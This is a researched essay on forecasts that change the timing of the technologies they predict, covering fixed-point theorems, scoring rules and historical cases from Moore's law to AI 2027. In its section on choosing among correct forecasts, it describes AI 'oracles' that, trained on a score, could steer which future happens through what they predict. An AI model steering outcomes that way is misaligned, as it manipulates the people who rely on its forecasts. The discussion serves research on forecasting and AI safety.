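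Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably have a small effect at first and a larger one later. Companies could keep using their older models while they waited, so they would lose only the new model's extra speed. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 90-day wait delays progress by about 15 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the delay is 60 days. With five more generations of models before a milestone, the total delay would be between about two and a half months and ten months. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which fits because the rule would slow AI research most when AI was doing most of the work.

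His limits on capability could move dates by years, because they have no fixed end. A company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to wait until it could, and nobody knows how long that would take. But these limits would need a law to enforce them in the United States and some agreement with China to keep a rival from taking the lead.

The chance of such an agreement could therefore matter far more to a forecaster than the pauses that have already happened. Suppose she thinks a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, which gives a median wait of about 7 years. A guaranteed six-week delay moves her median by six weeks. If she instead sees a 20% chance of an immediate agreement that holds everyone back for ten years, her median moves to almost 10 years. She has no trend to help her estimate that chance, because it depends on what a few governments come to expect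 of one another.

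## Can a published forecast still come true if people react to it?

Forecasts partly shape what governments and companies expect of one another. If a respected institute announces that a technology is five years away, investors may rush to fund it, or a government may hurry to restrict it. Either reaction could make the forecast wrong, even if it would have been right had the institute not published it. Researchers call such a forecast performative, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts.

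### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known description of these effects in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells of an imaginary bank that is sound one morning in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed.

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's definition, starts as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. The opposite, which he called a "suicidal prophecy" and later writers call self-defeating, changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts does not happen. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to that road and block it. Merton thought that predictions could change outcomes in this way only in human affairs, since predicting the return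 of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

He also warned that a self-fulfilling prophet will point to what happened as proof that he was right all along. This makes forecasts of technology hard to grade. Suppose a machine would take 20 years to build with the money now available, but a forecaster wrongly says 6, and her forecast attracts enough money to finish it in 6. Her record looks perfect, though her estimate was 14 years too short for the funding available when she made it. A forecaster who correctly foresees a disaster will look wrong if people then prevent it.

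### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the first formal reply came almost thirty years later. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may win votes for the leader or for the underdog. Both studies asked whether a forecaster could allow for the reaction and publish a figure that would be right once people had responded to it.

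Suppose a technology will arrive sooner if investors expect it sooner. If they expect it in *f* years, it takes

4 + 0.6*f* years.

Without a published forecast, investors expect the technology in 20 years, so it will take 16. The correct private forecast is therefore 16 years. But if a forecaster publishes that number and investors believe her, they will invest more, and the technology will arrive in 13.6 years. For a published forecast of *f* years to be accurate, it must satisfy *f* = 4 + 0.6*f*, which gives 10 years. This forecast is called a fixed point because it remains accurate after people react to it.

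Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a fixed point, a forecast that comes true even after people react to it, exists whenever the outcome lies within a bounded range and is a continuous function of the forecast. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

A drawing can prove this for a single quantity. It is a square with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 40 years, and the actual wait up the side, on the same scale. The forecast equals the wait on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the wait that would follow each possible forecast. At the left edge, where the forecast is 0, the curve cannot be below the diagonal, because no wait is shorter than 0. At the right edge, where the forecast is 40, it cannot be above the diagonal, because no wait is longer than 40. An unbroken curve from one edge to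 the other must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The condition about a bounded range matters more for dates than for prices or votes, because a technology may never arrive. If a project team treats every published forecast as its deadline and always finishes a year late, a forecast of *f* years produces a wait of *f* + 1. The team's response is continuous, but no forecast date can be correct. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving the probability that the technology arrives by a stated year, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

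### When a small change in the forecast makes the date jump

Investors and governments may change course at a threshold rather than gradually. Suppose a forecast of 8 years or less attracts enough investment to bring the technology in 6 years, while any longer forecast leaves it short of money and it takes 20. Or suppose a forecast of 8 years or less alarms the government into a pause, so the technology takes 15 years, while after any longer forecast it takes 6. The table shows how long the technology takes after several published forecasts in these two cases and in the gradual case above.

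| Published forecast | Gradual response | Early forecasts draw investment | Early forecasts trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 7.6 years | 6 years | 15 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| 15 years | 13 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| 20 years | 16 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| Correct forecasts | 10 years | 6 and 20 years | None |

In the investment case, forecasts of 6 years and 20 years would both come true if published. The response is discontinuous but still has two fixed points, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the technology would have taken 20 years without any forecast, the 6-year forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, while the 20-year forecast would have been correct even if unpublished.

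In the pause case, no published date can be correct. Without a forecast, the technology arrives in 6 years, but a forecaster who publishes that date causes the pause, which delays arrival to 15 years. If she allows for the pause and says 15, the government does not pause and the technology arrives in 6. Both forecasts are wrong by 9 years. She can reduce the error to about 2 years at best by saying "just over 8", though she knows the technology will not arrive then.

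### Can a probability restore a correct forecast?

Suppose the forecaster instead publishes the probability *p* that the technology arrives within ten years. It will do so if the government does not pause and will not if it does. Suppose also that the government becomes steadily more likely to pause as *p* rises, with the chance of a pause equal to 0.8*p*. The forecast is correct if

*p* = 1 − 0.8*p*,

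so *p* is 5/9, or about 56%. The chance of a pause is then 44%, and she can honestly say that the technology has a 56% chance of arriving in 6 years and a 44% chance of arriving in 15.

Whatever the exact formula, a correct probability exists as long as the chance of a pause changes continuously with the forecast. But it may be very hard to find precisely. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero when she publishes 50% to 100% when she publishes 60%. The correct forecast is then about 54.5%. If she publishes 56%, the chance of a pause is 60% and the technology has only a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. Her forecast is then 16 points too high, even though it is only 1.5 points above the correct one.

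If the government pauses development whenever the published probability of early arrival is above 50%, and never otherwise, no published probability can be correct, because any figure up to 50% makes early arrival certain and any higher figure makes it impossible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same "prophet's dilemma" for a forecast of Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing.

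In practice the forecaster rarely knows the threshold. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 60%, then from her perspective the chance of a pause rises smoothly over that range, and 54.5% is again the forecast that matches her beliefs. Her uncertainty about the threshold provides the continuity that the theorem requires. The government's decision is still abrupt, but her probabilities could be well calibrated over many such cases.

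A forecaster who knows the threshold could choose her forecast at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that random choice can keep forecasts calibrated however people react. In the threshold example, she could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 51%. The technology would arrive early half the time, which is within a point of both figures. This calibration seems of little use, because anyone who knew the threshold would know that a published 51% meant the technology would not arrive early. Perdomo's method for finding such forecasts also learns from many repeated outcomes, whereas a technology arrives only once.

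Boeken and colleagues prefer conditional forecasts. The forecaster says that the technology will take 6 years without a pause and 15 years with one, and both statements stay true whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures separately for several levels of future emissions. The method works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the date. If the 6-year forecast also attracts investors, the forecaster has to make it conditional on their money too. Readers will still want to know how likely a pause is, and any answer could affect whether the government pauses.

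### What the theorem leaves open

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events already arise in private prediction, before a forecast is published. On this view, anyone who can predict what would happen if she published nothing can also find a forecast that will come true after people react to it. Critics have challenged both the mathematics and the idea that it settles anything about real forecasts.

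One objection to Simon's proof is that it treats votes as continuous when they come in whole numbers, but the rounding error is tiny in a large electorate. A more serious objection is that people may not react continuously to a forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, including Henshel in 1995, thought continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. That conclusion seems too strong for large groups. Ten thousand investors may each face a yes-or-no choice, but if they have different thresholds for investing, total investment will change almost smoothly with the forecast. The objection is much stronger when the date depends on one government or a few companies.

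Critics have also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, and that Simon's proof was unnecessary because everyone knows that some published election forecasts come true. The theorem does assume that reactions are continuous, which has to be checked against evidence. But the proof isn't redundant, because the forecasts that came true may have done so because few people noticed them, and their success cannot show that a correct forecast exists when everyone notices.

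The theorem also doesn't show how to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe her. In the gradual example, suppose investors weight her forecast and their own guess of 20 years equally. The correct forecast is then 14.3 years. If she assumes they will believe her fully and publishes 10 years, the technology will take 13.

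Trial and error may be enough to correct a forecast that people make repeatedly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which a computer model settles on a stable set of predictions if its owners keep retraining it on the data its last predictions produced. The main condition is that people do not react too strongly. In the gradual example, repeated correction would take the forecast from 16 years to 13.6, then 12.2, then 11.3 and eventually to 10, with each error 0.6 times the last. But someone predicting when an invention will arrive sees only one outcome, and by then the forecast is useless. She has to make these corrections in her head, using a response function she has mostly guessed.

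Palacio-Vera thinks the difficulty of making a correct public forecast depends on who is reacting to it. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and trusts her completely, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible, because people learn from her announcement what to expect of one another. A company that leaves a crowded race behaves like a hermit, while one that invests only because its rivals do is a tracker. But the result for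 hermits is less useful for forecasting a single invention, because companies have few chances to learn from their mistakes before it arrives.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty. He found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

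Using more data can make it impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster learns the result of a secret laboratory test. If nobody reacts, the technology will take 10 years after a good result and 12 after a bad one. But if companies learn the result, they relax after a good one and work harder after a bad one, so the technology takes 11 years either way. If she publishes different dates for the two results, companies can infer the result from the date, and at least one of the dates will be wrong. If she publishes the same date for both, such as 11 years, companies learn nothing and the technology takes 10 or 12 years, so no pair of dates is correct for both results. Had she never seen the test result, she could have published an average of 11 years and been right on average. Continuity fails here even though nobody has a threshold, because forecasts of 10.99 and 11.01 years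 reveal the test result as clearly as forecasts of 10 and 12.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

Even if a correct forecast exists and the forecaster can find it, she may score better by publishing a different one. Forecasting tournaments often reward people using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The Brier score, for example, gives a penalty of (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, where *p* is the published probability. This rule is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who cannot influence the event minimizes her expected penalty only by publishing the probability she believes.

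That guarantee fails when the forecast affects the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes-or-no questions in which publishing a forecast moves the real probability part of the way towards it. Suppose a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and publication moves that chance three-tenths of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 70% is a fixed point and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.210. But under Chan's formula, the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 85%. This raises the real chance to only 74.5%, so she is wrong by more than ten points, yet her expected penalty falls to 0.201 because a more certain event is easier to score well on. For the same reason, she would have published 15% if the real chance had started at 30%.

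A forecast is a fixed point if it matches the actual probabilities after people react to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, they found that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

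They then asked whether a well-chosen reward rule could keep forecasters close to a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions it can, if there is a known limit on how much a change in the forecast changes the real probability. Under their rule, the stakes rise exponentially with the published probability. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half, and nobody is likely to offer such rewards. They also proved that any rule with the same guarantee must have stakes that vary enormously.

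With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence. This matters for timing forecasts because they have to divide probability among many years. Even "before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, or later" has three outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses. Under a version of the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by several percentage points or more.

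A sponsor could split the question into several yes-or-no ones, such as whether the technology will arrive by 2035 and whether it will arrive by 2050. But if the same person answers all of them, she can use her answer to one to influence another, so the original problem returns. Giving each question to a different person and paying each only for their own answer might help, if they do not work together.

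Chan suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and fining them if an audit finds that they misreported. This removes any reward for making an event more predictable, but the auditor has to find out what the forecaster really thought, perhaps decades before the event. Prediction markets are more promising. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, a market's forecast stays close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move it much, because each trader then bets as if their own trades didn't affect the outcome. The assumption that traders are small doesn't hold for a famous forecaster or a large company with a stake in the technology.

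Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to mislead either. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail for them, because the forecaster can influence which condition occurs. Suppose she can predict the date much better if there is a pause. She could exaggerate the danger of going ahead and so bring about the pause. She would then be scored only on the easier part of her forecast, because the part about going ahead could never be tested.

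### Which correct forecast should she publish?

When a situation has several fixed points, honesty alone does not determine which one a forecaster should publish. Oesterheld and colleagues return to Merton's example and imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Given how readers react, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. The expected Brier penalty for a correct forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster minimising this penalty would therefore avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank will probably survive, to 90%, where it will probably fail.

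This worries AI researchers because some have proposed building "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, as a safer alternative to systems that act in the world. An oracle trained to maximise its score could still learn to choose among futures by choosing what to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast. In the bank example, a repeatedly corrected forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The system no longer chooses the outcome that gives it the best score, but its starting forecast now determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

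One rule for a human forecaster is to disturb events as little as possible by choosing the fixed point closest to what would have happened if she had said nothing. In the investment example, she would publish 20 years, assuming the technology would take that long without her. The rule is attractive because she isn't using her reputation to direct other people's money. But it may also mean withholding a forecast of 6 years that would have been just as accurate, and if the technology were a vaccine, people would wait 14 more years for it.

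Another rule is to publish the forecast that leads to the best result. A forecaster who follows it is making policy as well as predicting, and people who disagree about the technology will disagree about her choice. Nearly everyone would rather have cheap solar panels in 6 years than in 20, but many would not say the same of advanced AI. She could also reasonably decide that being useful matters more than being correct. In the pause example, a forecast of 6 years will turn out wrong, but it may be the most useful one she can publish if the technology is dangerous and the government needs the time.

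Accuracy can also conflict with being informative. Perdomo gives an example in which the chance of an event always ends up within a percentage point of the published forecast. If the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it, she is almost perfectly calibrated, but her readers can predict the event no better than by tossing a coin. If she publishes 0%, the event has only a 1% chance of happening, and her readers can plan with confidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning, where a forecaster improves her accuracy by understanding the world better, and steering, where she improves it by pushing the world towards a more predictable state. Her score alone does not show which she did.

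In the investment example, the forecaster would probably be most honest if she published both dates with their conditions: 6 years if investors commit the money, and 20 if they don't. Either date alone would hide the fact that the timing depends on the investors. They will then ask how likely the others are to invest. If each of them invests only when the published chance of early arrival is at least 50%, she could answer 0% or 100% and be right either way, because her answer determines whether they invest. If she refuses to answer, they may rely on another forecaster who does.

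## Have published forecasts changed the dates of technologies?

We have to infer the effect of a real forecast, whereas in an invented example we know it because we chose the formula. It is easy to mistake an accurate forecast for an influential one. If a technology arrives on the predicted date, the forecast may have sped it up, or the forecaster may simply have been right.

To show that a forecast changed the date of a technology, someone must identify particular people who read it and then did something differently. The forecast must also have come before the decision it supposedly caused. The hardest part is usually giving a plausible account of what would have happened without the forecast. If somebody else would have prompted the same decision six months later, the forecast moved the decision by only six months.

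### Moore's law before the roadmaps

Scholars and journalists treat Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Mollick (2006). But the forecast kept changing. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Memory chips then quadrupled in capacity about every three years, so people settled on a doubling time of 18 months, as the economist Kenneth Flamm explains in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004). Because people kept revising the forecast to fit events, it would have looked accurate whether or not anyone acted on it.

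It is also unclear how Moore's early forecasts could have affected the industry. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 prediction. But the historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore used the forecasts to drive development at his own companies, and promoted them widely because Intel could not keep up the pace unless other firms developed the necessary materials and machines. Both accounts could be true if Intel's managers took the forecasts seriously long before most of the industry did.

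Mollick thinks competition from Japan did much to keep the industry on schedule around 1980. Most American companies tried new techniques on the next generation of memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years, the whole generation would have been late. But Japanese companies upgraded an older design and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. They would have had good reason to do this even if Moore had never published anything.

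### The semiconductor roadmaps

The case is much stronger for the 1990s, when the American chip industry began to publish target dates and organise its research around them. To make chips with smaller features, a company needs new machines for printing patterns on silicon, new chemicals, and new ways of etching and measuring. These come from different suppliers and must all be ready at the same time. If ten suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all ten will be is only 35%. So it helps to agree on a date and identify early which suppliers are likely to be late.

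SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987 with government money, helped organise this. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the process from inside the consortium. In 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas and worked out what each generation of chips up to 2007 would require. A second roadmap in 1994 extended the plan to 2010. Many experts doubted that Moore's law could last that long, but the organisers assumed it would, because nobody could agree on a slower rate. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which research to fund.

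The industry then beat the roadmap's dates. New generations had been arriving about every three years, and from 1992 SEMATECH tried to cut this to two. Flamm (2009) reports in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that the generation with 250-nanometre features arrived a year before the date in the 1994 roadmap. The next roadmap, in 1997, used the two-year interval. The table compares the 1994 dates with a steady two-year pace.

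| Smallest feature | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Date at a two-year pace |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometres | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 |
| 100 nanometres | 2007 | 2003 |
| 70 nanometres | 2010 | 2005 |

Intel began selling processors with 65-nanometre features around the start of 2006, about four years before the roadmap's date for 70 nanometres.

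The published dates turned out to be wrong, so they were not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. They probably worked more as dates to beat. Some people in the industry repeatedly asked for a slower pace, which would have been more profitable, but Flamm notes that no company could safely slow down when its rivals might not.

It is hard to say how much of the acceleration came from the roadmaps and how much from competition. Flamm credits both, though he is not neutral, because as a government official he helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. His price data suggest that the move from a new generation every three years to one every two explains only a small part of the change in memory prices. Prices fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995, and by 53% a year from 1995 to 1999. Each generation halves the area of silicon that a component needs. If the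 cost of processing a given area stays constant, cost per component falls by 21% a year with three-year generations and by 29% with two-year generations.

Some people think Moore's law would have held even if nobody had predicted it. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, the chip executive Wally Rhines argues that the cost of an electronic switch has followed a learning curve since vacuum tubes. This is good evidence that Moore did not create the trend. But on a learning curve, such as Wright's law, costs fall as companies produce more, so if the roadmaps led companies to make new chips sooner and sell more of them, costs would have fallen earlier.

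Demand also mattered, because sales of personal computers were booming in the mid-1990s and buyers would have rewarded faster progress even without coordination. When progress became harder, the industry did not keep to the agreed pace. In a later presentation, Flamm puts the interval between generations at about four years from 2014, and the international successor to the roadmap ended in 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The roadmaps probably brought some generations forward, but only while engineers could find ways to make smaller features and customers would pay for them. If the roadmaps had caused all of the acceleration, they would have brought the 70-nanometre generation forward by about four years, but the true figure is probably smaller.

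### Einstein's letter and the British estimate

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would probably be possible in the immediate future, and that extremely powerful bombs might follow, though this was much less certain. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which met on 21 October.

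The letter had an effect, but the committee moved slowly. It provided $6,000 for experiments and gave more thought to nuclear power than to weapons. In 1940 it became part of a new defence research organisation led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, who was not yet convinced that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war.

A British forecast did more to convince him. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. Einstein had thought a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air. Britain's MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, had been receiving the British papers and locking them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the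 United States in August to find out why nobody had replied, and pressed American scientists to act.

Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. The attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war two months later. The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and tested the first bomb in July 1945.

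The MAUD report passes the test better than Einstein's letter. It gave a date early enough to matter in the war, and Bush took its findings to the person who made the decision. The date was about a year and a half too early, but a more accurate one might have been less persuasive. But the report's influence is hard to separate from that of the war and the fear of a German bomb. American scientists were also becoming more optimistic on their own, so the decision might have come a few months later without the British.

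It is less clear that the letter changed the date. Frisch and Peierls's work did not depend on it, and Fermi had already told the US Navy about the possibility of a chain reaction in March 1939. But the early money supported the experiments that led to Fermi's reactor, which the project needed to make plutonium. Even a delay of a few months could have led to a much longer one, because Japan might have surrendered before the bomb was ready, and a government at peace might have finished it slowly or not at all.

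### The Lighthill report

Forecasts may also delay a technology if they fail publicly. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Other AI researchers made similar promises, and by the early 1970s some of the deadlines had passed.

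Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised in the 1950s and 1960s. He thought many methods worked only on small problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast on larger ones. The council then cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

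The Lighthill report could directly affect funding, since the council that commissioned it also controlled the money. But the council asked for the review partly because it already had doubts, and researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, were quarrelling among themselves. Lighthill measured the field against its failed promises, but he might have reached the same conclusion about its methods even if nobody had promised anything.

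In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut some AI projects in the mid-1970s, but disappointment was not its only reason. In 1969 Congress had told the department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which made open-ended AI research harder to fund regardless of what was written in Britain.

The cuts probably hurt Britain's position in AI more than they delayed modern systems. If Branwen is right that computers in 1970 were a million times too weak, more money for AI researchers would not have helped much, because computing power depended on the chip industry. Some of the research also moved abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and went to America after struggling to find funding in Britain. The field may still have lost useful ideas that nobody can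 now identify.

The funding returned partly because of another forecast. In the early 1980s Japan announced a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, and Britain responded in 1983 with a large computing programme of its own. The Japanese project fell well short of its aims, but by then its promises had influenced spending in other countries.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

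Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, helped to found the study of such cases, called the sociology of expectations. In work published in 1998, they described how a promise about a technology can become a requirement. If funders and companies accept a claim that a new field will be important, they put the field on their agendas and set aside money for it. Researchers who take the money then have to deliver what others promised. People outside the field may join because they fear being left behind.

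One of their cases was membrane technology, the use of thin filters to separate liquids or gases. Scientists and engineers had worked on different kinds of membrane for different purposes. Once promoters presented this work as a single promising field, governments and companies could support it as one. Much of the activity now described as membrane technology, including programmes and specialists, came after that.

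This account explains why a forecast can matter even if few people believe it. A chip supplier might privately doubt the roadmap but still work to its dates, because its customers will buy from someone else if it is late. The account also explains why failed promises hurt researchers. Funders who treated a promise as a commitment feel entitled to punish researchers for breaking it.

The theory is much less useful for estimating how far a date moved, because it is compatible both with a promise that brings a technology forward by ten years and with one that only changes which laboratory gets the money. Researchers also tend to study promises that attracted attention and rarely examine forecasts that were ignored.

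### "Situational Awareness" and Stargate

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that companies would build ever larger data centres to reach it, and that the US government would eventually take over the effort. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. Some people who follow AI have suggested that the essay helped cause Stargate by persuading Republicans to take AI seriously.

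The essay reached people near the White House. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers in September 2024, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might run a project to build superintelligence, cites both the essay and her post. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The recommendation fits the essay's argument, but the commission had already been worried about Chinese technology for years.

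The order of events weakens the claim about Stargate. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a supercomputer called Stargate that might cost $100 billion. Aschenbrenner cited reports of this plan as evidence in his essay, so the plan had some influence on the essay. The essay could still have helped the plan grow or win Trump's support. But OpenAI already wanted far more computing power, SoftBank was looking for large AI investments, and a new president had obvious reasons to welcome a private project of this size.

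Fortune (2025) attributes Aschenbrenner's rise to investors eager to put money into AI, Silicon Valley's excitement about AGI, and rivalry with China. The same factors could equally explain Stargate, in which case the essay's success and the investment would have come close together even if neither affected the other. None of the companies or officials involved appears to have credited the essay publicly.

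The best-documented way the essay may have influenced investment is through Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which had about $1.5 billion in October 2025, or 0.3% of the sum announced for Stargate. Money spent on shares also usually goes to their previous owner, not directly into building data centres.

Government policy is another reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's influence. He wanted much tighter security around AI, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions, finds that looser export controls and commercial deals went against what he expected. It rates his forecasts about computing and energy above those about politics. He may still have had some influence if officials accepted his case for a race and ignored his case for security. But they did not need him to believe in a race, and informed readers disputed his dates from the start. Two months after his essay appeared,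 *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that his case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### Did AI 2027 speed AI up or slow it down?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing China and AI kills everyone; in the other, a committee slows development and people survive. Critics have worried that readers would treat the race as inevitable. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society, called the attempt to predict outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She explains her objections in a Reboot podcast interview, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She wanted the scenario to show readers where they could change events, and says a friend who works on AI safety found it discouraging.

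According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the group did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. The group planned to publish recommendations later, and thought people would understand them better after seeing where events were heading. Kokotajlo also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underestimates his influence, and would have waited to publish the forecast until the recommendations were ready.

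In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer shows why it is hard to guess whether the scenario will delay superintelligence or hasten it. Some readers may want to slow down because they fear the technology, while others may want to go faster because they fear that China will build it first.

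There is little evidence that the scenario sped up or slowed down AI development. Trump made American dominance in AI official policy in January 2025, more than two months before the scenario appeared, so the scenario cannot have started that policy. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents with its own agents. The scenario may have made staff and politicians more willing to take those incidents seriously. Good evidence of that influence would be an internal memo, or testimony from someone who changed a decision after reading the scenario.

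Testimony of this kind exists for older warnings. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind to get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there for that decision, so his account is some evidence, though he was also provoking a critic. If he is right, someone who spent years warning about superintelligence helped to bring it closer, much as Szilard's fear of an atomic bomb led him to help start work on one. It is unclear how much closer, because deep learning would probably have attracted large investments after 2012 anyway.

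### Why successful warnings are hard to score

A warning that people act on is even harder to judge. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 40% chance of a disaster within ten years, and a reader thinks it equally likely that she is right and that the true chance is only 2%. If nobody acts and no disaster occurs in that time, the reader's confidence in her forecast should fall from 50% to 38%. If people act and halve the danger, whichever estimate is right, the absence of a disaster should lower the reader's confidence only to 45%. If their action removes the danger completely, the absence of a disaster would be no evidence about whether she was right.

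The Year 2000 computer problem is one example. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and there were few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy had done much less and also had little trouble. But those countries often had fewer old computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed, so the comparison doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary.

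A warning about the date of superintelligence would be harder to check than this, because we can't observe what would have happened if people had ignored it. If governments slow AI down in 2027 and superintelligence does not arrive, the forecaster can claim that her warning worked, and her critics can say that superintelligence was never coming. The best evidence would be how accurate her predictions were for the years before anyone reacted. That is one reason to grade the early parts of *AI 2027* separately, since they cover a year in which the leading companies had not begun to pause.

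## How can people forecast events that depend on their own decisions?

Some of the people who most want to know when a technology will arrive also influence when it does, such as a minister who has not yet decided whether to fund a reactor, or an AI company that decides how many people work on its next system. They know more about their own plans than outsiders do, but MacIntyre listed choices that people have not yet made among his four sources of unpredictability.

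### Predictions, intentions and targets

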